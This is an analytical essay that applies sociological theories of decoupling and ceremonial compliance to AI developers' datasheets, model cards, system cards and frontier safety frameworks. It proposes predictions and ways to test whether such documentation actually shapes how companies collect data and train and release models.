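# Ceremonial safety documentation at AI developers: what the theory of decoupling predicts and how to test it

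## Datasheets, model cards and system cards, and what filling them in was meant to do

AI developers publish several kinds of standard document about what they build. A datasheet describes a dataset, the text, images or recordings from which a model learns. Its makers answer set questions about why and how they made it and how others should use it. A model card is a short structured document on a trained model's intended uses, test results and limits. A system card is a longer report, released with a major model, on its safety tests and safeguards. A frontier safety framework is a company's policy on which test results should trigger which safeguards or delays. System cards and frontier safety frameworks come mainly from frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that train the most capable general AI models.

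Researchers designed the datasheet and the model card in 2018, partly to inform readers. The datasheet's designers also hoped that people who had to answer its questions would think about their work while they could still change it. But a company can publish a complete, well-written document and go on working exactly as before, and an outsider who has only the document may struggle to tell whether writing it affected the work.

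### Who writes the documents, when, and for whom

Datasheets come from electronics, where even the simplest component has a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020), first posted as a draft in March 2018, proposed the same for every machine learning dataset. The dataset's creators write the sheet, starting before they collect any data. Its main outside readers are people deciding whether to use the dataset, but policy makers, consumer advocates and the people whose data is in the dataset may also find the sheet valuable.

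*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) extended the idea from data to models. Whoever releases a model publishes a card of one or two pages with it. The card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Mitchell and colleagues mainly want developers to break test results down by group, and by combinations of groups such as age and sex, because a good average can hide a high error rate for some people. The intended readers include engineers choosing a model, regulators, and people affected by a model, who might use its card to seek a remedy.

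Mitchell and colleagues note in the template that the training data section "may not be possible to provide in practice", and they did not expect companies to reveal proprietary training techniques. A developer can therefore follow the template faithfully and disclose very little about how it trained the model. The format still spread. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) calls it the primary framework for documenting models and credits its popularity to its adoption by Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models.

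Frontier developers' documents have long exceeded two pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, is about 210 pages long, and Anthropic's own staff ran most of the tests it reports. The company publishes a system card with each model release, covering the model's capabilities, its safeguards and the decision to deploy it. It also issues separate risk reports, each covering all its models. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), the most useful part of a system card for an organisation considering a system is the account of known weaknesses, because the organisation can add its own controls to compensate for them.

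Very little of this length goes to training data. Anthropic covers data and training in less than a page, which describes a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on the subject, about "diverse datasets" and a filtering pipeline. OpenAI gives the types and quantities of data in a separate document, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which follows a template required by EU law. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards at length, covered Anthropic's November release of version 5.2 of its model in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). He titled his notes on the first section of the card "The Usual Model Training Summary".

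The names "model card" and "system card" don't reliably indicate what a document contains, so anyone comparing developers has to go by what each document covers. Google prefers "model card", and the stated purpose of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) is to give essential information on limitations, mitigations and safety performance. But the company's card for *Gemini 3.8 Flash* reports whether the model met its launch thresholds for child safety and how it stands under the company's frontier safety framework, the kind of information that Anthropic and OpenAI put in system cards. Meta has used "system card" for 22 explanations of how Facebook and Instagram rank what people see.

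Unlike all of these documents, a frontier safety framework is written before the company has the model in question. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) dates the first ones to late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, is a set of protocols for severe risks from highly capable models. The research organisation METR compared such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that their shared core is a list of capability thresholds. A developer tests whether a model is approaching a threshold. If it is, the developer must protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft and add safeguards against misuse. If those measures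 are not enough, it must halt development or deployment. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that at least twelve companies had published or announced a framework by November 2025. Many of the measures were voluntary.

The primary readers of a framework are therefore the company's own decision-makers, and it gives them instructions of the form "if the tests show this, do that". Datasheets and model cards do not require anyone to act on the answers, so they can affect the work only through the people who write or read them. The datasheet's designers described in some detail how that should happen.

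### The datasheet's questions and workflow

Gebru and colleagues list just over fifty questions in seven groups, which roughly follow the life of a dataset.

| Group | Some of what the creators explain | When they answer |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | The dataset's purpose, who made it, who funded it | At the relevant stage |
| Composition | What the items are and how many; errors; confidential, offensive or sensitive content; whether a reader could identify individuals | After collection, having read the questions before it |
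| Collection process | How and when they got the data; who did the work and for what pay; ethical review; notice, consent and ways to withdraw it | After collection, having read the questions before it |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What they removed or altered; whether they kept the raw data | After this work, having read the questions before it |
| Uses | Past uses, other possible uses, and tasks to avoid | At the relevant stage |
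| Distribution | Who will receive the dataset, how, and under what licence | Before distribution |
| Maintenance | Who looks after it, how they will correct errors, how long they may keep personal data | Before distribution |

Dataset creators are meant to read all the questions before they collect any data, so that they can spot problems early, and then answer each group of questions during the stage it concerns. They may skip questions that do not apply and adapt others to their field, so a gap in a datasheet is not in itself a fault.

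This procedure has two aims. For creators, the primary aim is to reflect on their assumptions, on possible harms, and on what others might do with the data. Gebru and colleagues expected that this reflection might lead creators to change how they collected the data. For users, the aim is to get enough information to choose a suitable dataset and avoid misusing it. A datasheet can achieve one aim without the other. As examples, Gebru and colleagues filled in datasheets for two well-known datasets that other people had made years earlier, one of face photographs and one of texts for studying opinion. They chose these largely because the original creators had documented them so well. The finished datasheets are informative for users, but they were written too late to change how the creators collected the data.

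Gebru and colleagues expressly reject three uses of the datasheet, starting with automatic completion. Software that fills in the answers is convenient, but it removes the occasion for reflection, and with it the chance to change course. They also did not want the questions to serve as a checklist, and worded them to discourage a bare yes or no. Finally, they did not offer the datasheet as verification or proof of what a dataset contains. It is the dataset creators' own account, so its reliability depends on their candour.

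During about a year of revision, product teams at two large American technology companies tried out the datasheet questions. Teams tended to avoid a separate section on legal and ethical considerations in an early version, so Gebru and colleagues spread its contents over the stages of the work. On the advice of outside lawyers, they also stopped asking directly whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for relevant facts instead.

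"Datasheets for Datasets" acknowledges that a datasheet takes time, may expose a company to legal risk, and will probably not get written unless it fits the way a team already works, which in some cases means recording less. Among the benefits, it lists an opportunity for creators to distinguish themselves "as prioritizing transparency and accountability". A company can gain that benefit just by publishing the sheet, even if nobody reflected on anything while filling it in.

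### One question, answered two ways

One of the questions on collection is whether the people in the dataset consented to the collection and use of their data. If they did, the creators should describe how they asked for consent and reproduce the exact wording. A follow-up question is whether people can later withdraw consent.

Suppose that a company with a language-learning app wants to train a speech recognition model for sale, and plans to use recordings that learners have made while practising. (The company and both answers are invented.) The engineers in charge read the datasheet's questions before they assemble the data. They get as far as consent, look up what learners had agreed to, and stop. Some months later their answer reads:

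> We left out the recordings we first planned to use, because learners had let us store them to mark their pronunciation and nobody had asked them about training a product for other companies. From 4 March the app asked for that consent on a separate screen (wording attached), and 11,300 of 38,000 learners agreed. Those who agreed were younger than our users as a whole, so we paid 600 people over fifty to record the same sentences. Anyone can withdraw in the settings, and we then drop their recordings from the next version.

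Now suppose that nobody opens the template until the model is finished. A week before the launch, a member of the policy staff who had no part in the collection fills it in:

> Yes. All users accept our terms of service, which permit us to use data to develop and improve our products. We collected the data in line with applicable law and our privacy policy.

The old recordings are all still in the dataset, and the model has already been trained on them. Every sentence of this answer may be true. A reviewer who checks only whether the company filled in the consent section will give both versions full marks.

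They differ in engagement, which means that people answer a template's questions during the work and can change that work in response. Both the timing and the authority are necessary. The policy officer came too late to fix the problem, and a junior contractor who noticed it in the first week but had no say over which recordings went in would have been equally unable to fix it.

A candid answer can meet the datasheet's aim of informing users and still leave the collection as it was. If the policy officer had written, "No, we never asked them", a customer worried about privacy would have learned something valuable. Engagement does not guarantee a change, either. A team may read the consent question in good time and find that it has already asked everybody properly. One unchanged dataset is therefore little evidence of whether a team engaged. But if people engage with dozens of questions over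 many projects, it would be odd if no decision ever changed.

There is some evidence that both timing and authority matter. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviewed 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 22 papers with findings on their use. It distinguishes the process of documenting from the resulting document, since either might improve how a company manages risk. Practitioners under time pressure sometimes copy text from the documentation of a different system, and those who record nothing during development often forget what they later need to write down. In one study the review describes, practitioners who had documentation for a dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns without prompting, but they struggled to turn those concerns into a plan of action, as did practitioners without documentation. The review found little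 evidence that directly links documentation to better governance, so the designers' hopes remain plausible but largely untested.

The invented company also had an easy task, because it could ask its users for consent. Gebru and colleagues acknowledged that many datasets are scraped from websites, and that the people who create these datasets have no way of requesting consent. A frontier developer that trains on a large part of the public web would have to answer "no" to the consent question for most of its data, however conscientiously it read the question. It can still make other choices, for instance which sites to leave out. Anthropic reports that its web crawler follows standard practice on robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner indicates which pages crawlers may visit. An answer that never changes may therefore mean that the developer is indifferent, or only that the question doesn't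 suit its work.

Frontier developers' documents may have some effect. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI states that its Preparedness Framework required safeguards even for use of the model inside the company, and that it paused non-compliant work until the work complied. If that is accurate, a published policy delayed work at a leading developer, although the only evidence is OpenAI's own account. Organisational sociologists use the term "decoupling" for the opposite case, a lasting separation between an organisation's formal policies and what it does or achieves. Do frontier developers fill in their templates without changing how they train or release models, and if they do, is decoupling the reason?

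## What decoupling is and why organisations do it

Sociologists developed the idea of decoupling in the 1970s, partly from work on American public schools. The standard view at the time, which went back to Max Weber, was that organisations have departments, written policies and set procedures because these are the most effective way to coordinate complicated work. But researchers who studied organisations kept finding that people broke the rules, that many decisions had no effect, and that inspections were too vague to control anything. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, proposed an explanation of why organisations keep adding formal structure if it does so little to control the work. Most later research on decoupling starts from their explanation.

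### From approved rules to separate work

Modern societies have settled ideas about what a proper organisation contains, such as a personnel department, up-to-date accounting and a safety programme. Laws, courts, professions and public opinion back these ideas. Meyer and Rowan call them myths because people take them for granted as the rational way to do things, whatever their effect on the work. The term doesn't imply that the ideas are false, and some began as practices that worked well somewhere.

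An organisation that adopts the practices expected of it gains legitimacy, the judgement of outsiders and staff that it acts properly, and legitimacy brings support and resources. An organisation that does without them looks negligent. One example in the article is the No Smoking sign. Whether or not anybody enforces the sign, a company needs one to avoid charges of negligence and, in extreme cases, closure by the state. An economist's forecast can work in the same way. Perhaps nobody in the company reads or believes it, but it reassures investors, and if the plan fails, managers can cite it as evidence that they acted prudently. Ceremonial adoption, which means taking up a practice for the approval it brings without using it to guide work, can therefore be well worthwhile.

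Meyer and Rowan argue in their Proposition 3 that organisations that build socially approved elements into their formal structure gain legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival, regardless of efficiency. For example, people and governments keep funding schools and hospitals almost automatically, regardless of whether the schools educate anyone or the hospitals cure anyone.

Approved rules are general, so they may not fit the work at hand. An official curriculum may not suit the pupils in the room, and a conventional treatment may make little sense for a given patient. Following the rules also costs money, and rules from different sources often contradict each other. An organisation can respond in several ways, but each has a drawback. If it refuses the rules, it loses the support that comes with them. If it follows them rigidly and cuts itself off from outside dealings, its staff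 and supporters eventually lose patience. If it admits that its official structure does not fit its work, it loses its legitimacy. If it promises reform, it concedes that its current structure is flawed.

The remaining option is decoupling, which means separating the official structure from the organisation's activities, and parts of the structure from one another. According to Proposition 4, organisations do this because attempts to enforce the structure would bring conflict and a loss of legitimacy. In the article's account, managers delegate work to professionals and do not monitor it. They define goals as activities, so a hospital's goal is to treat patients rather than cure them, and a school's is to produce students rather than learning. They also avoid figures that might reveal a gap: hospitals try to ignore data on cure rates, and schools play down measures of achievement. Staff sort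 out practical problems informally, and the daily work stays orderly.

Since nobody looks closely at results, confidence has to rest on a general assumption that everyone is doing their job properly, which Meyer and Rowan call the logic of confidence and good faith. Their Proposition 5 is that the more an organisation takes its structure from the approved myths, the more elaborately its people display confidence, satisfaction and good faith, to each other and to outsiders. For example, a head teacher might praise the staff at every public event, regardless of how good the lessons are, to display confidence in them.

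Proposition 6, which follows fairly directly, is that such organisations try to minimise inspection and evaluation, both by their own managers and by outsiders. An inspection may uncover something embarrassing, and even one that finds nothing does damage by implying that people might not be competent or honest. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government departments mostly cooperate. They accept credentials and vague goals at face value because this is more stable than relying on inspection. Meyer and Rowan note that American state governments often insisted on evaluating special grants for education and welfare, but did not ordinarily evaluate the programmes they funded routinely.

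### Output that is hard to judge, and the question of fraud

This applies more to some organisations than to others. Meyer and Rowan describe a scale with producers whose output is easy to evaluate at one end. Their customers can inspect what they buy, success depends on efficiency, and managers have every reason to make sure that work follows the official procedures. At the other end, where Meyer and Rowan expect decoupling, are organisations whose methods are uncertain and whose output is hard to evaluate, such as schools, government bureaucracies, and research and development units. Customers and governments can examine each car a manufacturer makes, and even discredit it in court, but they would find it much harder to do the same with a high school graduate.

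An organisation's place on this scale can change. American schools once provided fairly specific training, which people judged by strict standards of efficiency. Over time they came to provide loosely defined services, which people judge by certificates. Sometimes the change goes the other way and the standards become clearer. Anyone applying the theory therefore has to ask how well outsiders can evaluate a particular output at a particular time, because the industry alone doesn't determine this.

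Meyer and Rowan do not equate decoupling with lying. They write that the confidence and good faith which ceremony produces are "in no way fraudulent". They argue that people who publicly commit themselves to the official picture also commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes. Where the official rules suit the work badly, ceremony may be the most reasonable way to get people to do their best. Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether decoupling is bad for society. It may shelter ineffective work, but it may also do more good in the long run by keeping people loyal to larger purposes that a narrow pursuit of efficiency would sacrifice.

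Later writers are often less forgiving. In *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, a review of four decades of research, Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017) describe the original concept as a conscious disconnect between structure and practice. They add that organisations that decouple must avoid close inspection or face exposure as frauds. Whether "fraud" is the right word depends a good deal on what outsiders believe. If an accrediting agency would rather not know, the school has hardly deceived it. *Symbolic pressures and the subtle dynamics of the institutional game* goes further, arguing that policymakers often promote a practice while silently expecting organisations to understand that ceremonial adoption is enough. A customer who relied on the same practice might still have good reason to feel cheated. Separate evidence is therefore needed to show whether anyone meant to deceive and whether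 anyone was harmed, even after decoupling has been found.

### Why organisations come to look alike

Meyer and Rowan expected the organisations in an industry to resemble each other on paper and to differ widely in practice. DiMaggio and Powell's *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) examines the resemblance. The article grew partly out of Powell's observation that students in colourful clothes would dash into the bathrooms before job interviews and come out in muted business dress, as the Stanford Graduate School of Business recounts in *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*.

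DiMaggio and Powell describe three pressures that make organisations more alike:

- Coercive pressure comes from those with power over an organisation. A state can punish a company that lacks a required procedure, and a large customer can refuse to buy from a supplier without a certificate.
- Mimetic pressure, or imitation, comes from uncertainty. Managers who don't know what works copy organisations that seem successful or influential.
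- Normative pressure comes mainly from professions. People with the same training carry the same idea of proper practice into every organisation that hires them.

The evidence for this is patchier than the article's fame might suggest. Boxenbaum and Jonsson report one analysis of many studies that found all three pressures make organisations more similar. But the theory never specified in what respects they should become similar, and after three decades of research the two reviewers still found it hard to say how well the evidence supports it. Researchers found more similarity among American schools at the higher levels of administration than at the lower levels, which are closer to the teaching. That fits the idea that structure converges more readily than work does. In American higher education, however, colleges' programmes became less alike as the field matured, apparently because colleges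 were competing for students.

A practice can also spread for reasons that have little to do with approval, such as when the state pays organisations to adopt it or when they have learned from others that it works. So even if every organisation in an industry has the same document, that does not prove that any of them adopted it for show.

The kind of pressure organisations face seems to affect whether they carry out a practice after adopting it. In the research that Boxenbaum and Jonsson review, organisations were more likely to decouple under strong coercion, especially if they distrusted whoever was applying it. Those that adopted a practice late, in response to pressure and without much need for it, were less likely to carry it out than early adopters. Organisations that believe in a practice are more likely to carry it out, but may still not do so.

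### Policies that nobody follows and policies that do not work

For a long time, research on decoupling mostly studied organisations that did not follow their own policies. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) call this policy-practice decoupling and distinguish it from means-ends decoupling, in which an organisation carries out its policy but the policy does little for the goal it was meant to serve. They consider means-ends decoupling more common and more consequential today.

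The invented company with the language-learning app illustrates both. Suppose its written policy requires engineers to read the datasheet's questions before they collect any recordings. If someone on the policy staff always fills in the sheet a week before the launch instead, the company's practice does not match its policy. Now suppose the engineers do follow the policy, and the app asks every learner for consent on a separate screen. Most learners tap "agree" without reading because they want to get back to their lesson, so they have not made an informed choice even though the company has followed its policy.

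An outsider who finds the first problem can ask the company to keep its word, but asking achieves nothing with the second problem, because the company has already kept it.

Bromley and Powell expect the balance to shift towards means-ends decoupling because demands for accountability and transparency are growing. These demands put pressure on organisations to follow their own policies. But it is usually much easier to check that staff have followed a procedure than to find out whether the procedure did any good. An organisation under scrutiny can therefore satisfy its critics that it follows its procedures without establishing whether they work.

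This form of decoupling can also take more time and resources than simply ignoring a policy. Bromley and Powell expect organisations that try to monitor activities with unclear effects to develop more complicated internal structures, reform themselves endlessly, and divert resources from their core goals. For example, *Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012) cites earlier work on companies that set up audit committees and appoint audit officers chiefly to deal with outside auditors. The audits take place, and the people who run them work hard, but the work may have little connection to the organisation's purpose.

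In the same article, Bromley and colleagues studied strategic planning in a random sample of 200 charitable organisations around San Francisco, 93 of which had a plan or were writing their first one. The directors' reasons for planning varied, and for some it was a condition of funding. Some directors had become fervent believers in planning. Others had a plan but never put it into practice, either because they didn't want to or because they lacked the skills. Still others planned regularly but could not connect their planning with the organisation's existing priorities. An organisation that lacks skills or staff can therefore leave a policy on paper even if it intended to follow it.

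The concept of decoupling is ambiguous because a policy may fail one goal and serve another. Bromley and colleagues judge practices by the organisation's own core goals, and give recycling as an example of a practice whose contribution may be tenuous. But an office recycling scheme that does very little for a company's business can still recycle a great deal of paper. If the question is whether the scheme works, it should be judged by its designers' goal. Datasheets would then be judged by their designers' two aims, to make dataset creators reflect and to inform users, and not by the developer's commercial success.

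### Faking it and muddling through

These accounts explain why a company might decouple, but not why a competitor under the same pressures does not. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) examines this question by comparing 17 multinational corporations in seven industries. The researchers grouped the companies in pairs and threes, largely matched by industry, size and geographic spread. Each group contained at least one company that consistently carried out its corporate social responsibility policies and at least one that did so poorly or unevenly. Between late 2005 and early 2007, the researchers conducted 359 interviews, 169 with executives and 190 with outsiders such as campaigners, regulators and trade unions.

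All 17 companies mentioned social benefit in their mission statements, published an ethical code, and reported at least partly according to the Global Reporting Initiative, a set of guidelines for social and environmental reports. Sixteen had joined the UN Global Compact, whose members promise to behave responsibly and monitor themselves. The one that hadn't was among the companies that carried out their policies best. To tell the companies apart, Crilly and colleagues had to look at things like performance targets, the criteria for appraising managers, and how the companies made decisions and ran their operations.

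They then looked for combinations of conditions that went with decoupling. One condition was information asymmetry, where managers know far more about a firm's practice than outsiders do. To estimate it, the researchers compared outsiders' ratings of companies with those of a rating agency that had better data. Outsiders consistently rated banks and food companies too highly, and when asked why, they pointed to schemes such as the Global Compact. Outsiders knew more about chemical companies, whose emissions data are public. The other conditions were whether outsiders agreed on what companies should do, whether managers agreed among themselves, and whether executives saw social responsibility mainly as a business opportunity or as a way to reduce risk.

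Three companies were "faking it". Outsiders could not easily see what they did, their executives mostly wanted to reduce risk, and managers who wanted to carry out the policies had few resources. All three put social responsibility under communications or corporate relations. An executive at one, a food and drink company, said it had won awards for its reputation but needed to change its behaviour. After the interviews, Crilly and colleagues had little doubt that these companies had chosen not to act.

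Another three were "muddling through". Outsiders wanted different things from them, and so did their own managers. Each region or business unit interpreted the policy in its own way, or failed to reproduce what had worked elsewhere, though head office had not set out to deceive anyone. A campaigner who had visited one technology company's factories in China said that even the head office didn't have enough information about conditions there. This kind of decoupling occurred even when a company had little chance of hiding it.

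Someone who can see only the documents would struggle to tell the two patterns apart, but they call for different responses. Better public information would make faking harder. It would help less at a company that is muddling through, which needs someone with the authority to settle what the policy means and make sure every unit follows it. Louder criticism may not help either. Crilly and colleagues warn that aggressive campaigns can push executives towards reducing risk, and so towards complying with the letter of the rules.

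A second food and drink company carried out its policies, although it worked in the same opaque industry as the one with the awards and could have hidden just as much. Its executives saw a business advantage in earning the trust of suppliers, communities and governments. Outsiders found it hard to tell good companies from bad in that industry, so they were wary of all of them, and a company that could prove itself had something to gain. Other companies carried out their policies because their managers agreed on what the business owed to society, even where outsiders did not. Information asymmetry seems to give companies an opportunity to fake compliance, which they take only if they also have a motive.

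These findings are only suggestive, because each pattern of decoupling rests on three companies. Together, the two patterns have a coverage score of 0.58, where 1 would mean they explained every case of decoupling in the sample, so much of it has some other explanation. In one mining or oil company, for example, the managers agreed with each other, but they took a narrow view of their responsibilities and spent little on the policy. Crilly and colleagues also point out that their method finds conditions that occur together but cannot establish causation.

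### When stricter rules make results worse

Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, argues that when companies leave policies on paper, writing stricter rules and enforcing them can make things worse. The argument concerns fields in which observers have difficulty seeing what organisations do, working out what causes what, and measuring the results. Its main example is voluntary sustainability standards such as Fairtrade, which certify that producers meet social and environmental requirements.

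In such a field, some producers will pretend to comply because they can. Others will want to comply but not know how, because it is hard to tell what causes what and everyone around them does things differently. The people who run a standard sensibly respond to both problems, and raise compliance, by writing concrete, uniform rules, rewarding those who follow them, sending inspectors, and teaching what they regard as best practice.

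The same measures get in the way of the goal. A rule that is easy to inspect usually addresses one part of a complex problem and may make another part worse. A uniform rule will suit some places better than others. A producer who knows of a better solution may not be allowed to use it.

Many standards ban child labour, for example. Wijen quotes critics of Fairtrade who report small farmers saying that enforcing the ban could reduce a family's income, and with it the children's chances of going to school. A farm could pass every inspection while the children the ban was supposed to protect ended up worse off. Wijen suggests that in a very poor region it might be better to limit children's hours and tasks and require the employer to provide some schooling. But an inspector would find this more complicated rule harder to check than a ban.

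Strict, uniform rules therefore narrow the gap between policy and practice but tend to widen the gap between means and ends, while flexible rules do the reverse. Wijen thinks good design can reduce this trade-off but not remove it. A standard's designers can work out a rule's likely side effects before imposing it. They can select and train members who share the standard's goals, so that fewer detailed rules are needed. They can also apply a few principles to everyone and adapt the other rules to groups of similar cases, as some agricultural standards do.

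This is a theoretical argument with illustrations, and the child labour example comes from the standard's opponents. Studies of what sustainability standards achieve do not settle the matter, since some found benefits, some modest benefits, and others none or even harm. Wijen also limits the claim to opaque fields. There is less reason to expect a trade-off where people better understand how a rule produces its result. In athletics, for example, everyone can see who won and what counts as fair, so strict drug tests need not undermine fair play.

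Haack and Schoeneborn (2014) raise two objections in their reply, *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?* First, they think "means-ends decoupling" is a misleading name. Decoupling originally concerned approval, because an organisation adopts a policy for what it signifies to others. Whether the policy works is a technical question about costs, performance and design, which other theories already address. Second, they argue that goals are not fixed enough to measure a policy's distance from them, because people discover and renegotiate their goals as they go along, often in light of the means they happen to have.

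The dispute about the name matters little to someone assessing a company, so long as they ask separately whether the company follows its policy and whether the policy works. The remark about goals matters more in practice, because a company whose policy fails to achieve its original goal can revise the goal until the policy appears to succeed. An assessor can guard against this by looking up what the goal was when the company adopted the policy.

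The other objection is that Wijen treats decoupling as a fixed state, when it may be a stage. A company that publicly promises more than it does gives its critics a promise to hold it to. Its managers may become "morally entrapped", in Haack and Schoeneborn's phrase, and gradually change the company's practice to match what they have said. On this view, decoupling can be how companies eventually come to follow a standard, and trying to eliminate every empty promise might stop some companies from eventually doing what they promised.

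A gap between policy and practice can close or widen over time. Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe American employers who created posts to signal compliance with equal-opportunity law, but the people they hired took the job seriously and changed how the organisation worked. They also describe a company whose hollow compliance programme let unsound sales practices spread until they were too widespread to hide. Early on, the two cases might have looked much the same to an outsider. An assessor who sees a gap at a single moment therefore has little basis for predicting whether the company will close it, and needs to know whether it has narrowed since the company adopted the policy.

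## What the theory predicts for AI documentation, and the rival explanations

Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling where outsiders have trouble judging what an organisation produces, and frontier developers fit that description only in part. They are largely research organisations, whose work is hard to judge, but they also sell a product that anyone can try. Customers soon notice if a model writes bad code, but using it doesn't tell them whether the people whose writing it learned from had consented, or how much dangerous material got past the company's filters. The theory therefore predicts more decoupling in the parts of a document that customers can't check by using the model, so an assessor should apply it to one field at a time.

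### Five predictions and what would count against them

The theory predicts that developers' documents will resemble each other more than their practices do. Headings and stock phrases come from shared templates, laws and competitors' cards, while engineers clean data in whatever way suits their own tools, budgets and deadlines. Similar documents are little evidence by themselves, because a shared template would produce them anyway. An assessor could choose two developers that describe their removal of personal data in nearly the same words and check what each one's software removes. Evidence against the theory would be that both remove much the same things, or that the documents differ wherever the practices do.

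The theory also predicts that developers will fill in the descriptive fields and leave performance data vague or absent. Decoupled organisations define their goals as activities, such as "We filter our training data for dangerous material." The share of dangerous material that the filter missed would measure its performance, and the theory predicts that this figure will be hard to find. Benchmark scores are no substitute, because they measure the model rather than the safeguard. If a developer published its filter's miss rate with every model, including when the rate got worse, that would be strong evidence against the prediction.

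Figures are probably a better clue than wording to whether AI documentation is ceremonial. According to London Business School's *Weasel words*, an article on companies' sustainability reports, firms publish very similar content whether or not they carry out their commitments, but their style differs. The underlying study, *Grammar of decoupling* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2016), proposes that deception shows in the linguistic properties of a company's statements. If the same holds for AI, a datasheet with a paragraph on consent is only slightly more reassuring than one without.

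The third prediction is that if the document's purpose is to satisfy outsiders, a company will save its engineers' time by assigning it to people who are good at dealing with outsiders. They will tend to write it late, when awkward questions can no longer cause delays. The theory would be less credible if the people who choose the training data regularly wrote the document before training began and had the authority to change the plan.

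Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, argue that a company ethics office has power only if closing it would quickly disrupt the rest of the organisation. Google's external advisory council on AI, announced in March 2019, looks weak by this standard. Its members were unpaid volunteers who were to meet four times a year and make recommendations that research teams could ignore. Google dissolved it after nine days, following criticism of its membership. An assessor can test a documentation team's authority in the same way, by asking whether any training run or release would have to wait if the team stopped work tomorrow.

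The theory predicts that developers will limit inspection and that outsiders will mostly let them. AI developers have plenty of critics, but scrutiny from competitors and opponents is compatible with the theory. Meyer and Rowan noticed that the American federal government took an interest in evaluating social services partly to undercut the state, local and private authorities that ran them, and usually left its own programmes alone. Routine scrutiny from customers, investors and friendly regulators would be harder to explain. A developer would also provide telling evidence against the theory if it gave independent investigators its internal records, let them publish what they found, and invited them back after a bad report. An inspection that only confirmed that a document exists would not count, since Meyer and Rowan expected organisations to turn inspection itself into a ceremony.

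Finally, the gap between a developer's documents and its work should narrow when outsiders can see the work. Faking compliance is easier where managers know much more than outsiders do, so a new disclosure rule or a leak should bring the work closer to the documents. The parts of the work that outsiders can test should already match their description better than the parts they can't. If the gap stayed just as wide after practice became visible, concealment would explain it poorly. The developer might still be muddling through, since Crilly and colleagues (2012) found that decoupling can emerge unintentionally when parts of a company respond locally, without firm-wide coordination. Visibility may also lead a company to follow its procedures without making those procedures effective, so this prediction covers only policy-practice decoupling.

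Safety documentation can become ceremonial without anyone intending it, for example when a team copies last year's model card without thinking. *Variations in Practice Adoption* (Gondo and Amis, 2013) argues that researchers have wrongly attributed differences in how organisations adopt a practice to conscious decisions, when people may engage with it more or less consciously. It also distinguishes accepting a practice from implementing it.

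### Other reasons for a thin or useless document

Documents could look much like ceremonial ones from outside for several other reasons. The thin answers would appear in different places depending on the reason, and someone with access to the company would find different evidence.

| Explanation | Where public answers are thin | What an inspector would find inside |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony | Where an answer would reveal results | Little beyond the public text, and no decision that depended on it |
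| Trade secrecy | Where a competitor could use the answer | A fuller version that engineers use |
| Legal risk | Where someone suing the company could use the answer | Fuller drafts that lawyers cut |
| Shortage of time | Unevenly, and worst on rushed projects | Unfinished notes, and staff who wanted to do more |
| Practice already sound | In few places | Good decisions older than the template |
| Open non-compliance | Where the developer has declined to answer | Whatever practice the developer has, good or bad |

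Trade secrecy is, in principle, the easiest rival explanation to check. A competitor would gain a lot from knowing the exact mix of a developer's training set, but much less from knowing whether the developer asked people for consent or what it paid the workers who labelled the data. If a developer is silent on all of these, secrecy explains only part of the silence. Secrecy also doesn't explain late drafting, because engineers can write a frank internal datasheet in the first week and publish a shorter one. But a developer may have both real secrets and a ceremonial datasheet, and the secrets make it easier to hide that the datasheet is ceremonial.

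Legal risk gives a company reason to publish a document but say little in it. Like Meyer and Rowan's No Smoking sign, the document helps the company avoid claims of negligence, but a specific admission in it can help a claimant. A company advised by cautious lawyers would therefore publish a complete form with guarded answers, just as a company engaged in ceremony would. To tell legal caution from ceremony, an assessor would need the earlier drafts, or evidence that the answers had affected decisions before the lawyers saw them.

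People who care a lot about the questions may still do nothing about them because they are short of time. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed 14 people who design, study or govern AI systems meant to combat human trafficking. One, who was working on a tool to estimate the risk of forced labour, had concluded that responsible work required close contact with the people who would use the tool or be affected by it. The fellowship that funded the work provided no resources, connections or mandate for this contact, and the prototype remained unfinished. Another interviewee, whose team managed to do fieldwork and revise repeatedly, credited the "luxury of time" at a research institute.

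If documents are weak because teams lack time, a later deadline or more staff should improve them and change some decisions too. If the documents are ceremonial, more staff would improve the prose but leave the decisions the same. A recent adopter also deserves some patience, since corporate responsibility standards typically enter an organisation's routines well after the organisation endorses them, according to *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment*. But both explanations become less convincing with each new model. A company that raises billions and still doesn't spare its engineers for a few days, model after model, has chosen to put other work first. The result is then decoupling, even if nobody adopted the template for show.

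Biddle and colleagues describe a related case, an ethics office that has real power but gives way when managers are anxious about a deadline. An assessor who looked only at unhurried projects would think well of such a company, so the projects to examine are those in which following the document would have required a sacrifice, such as a missed deadline.

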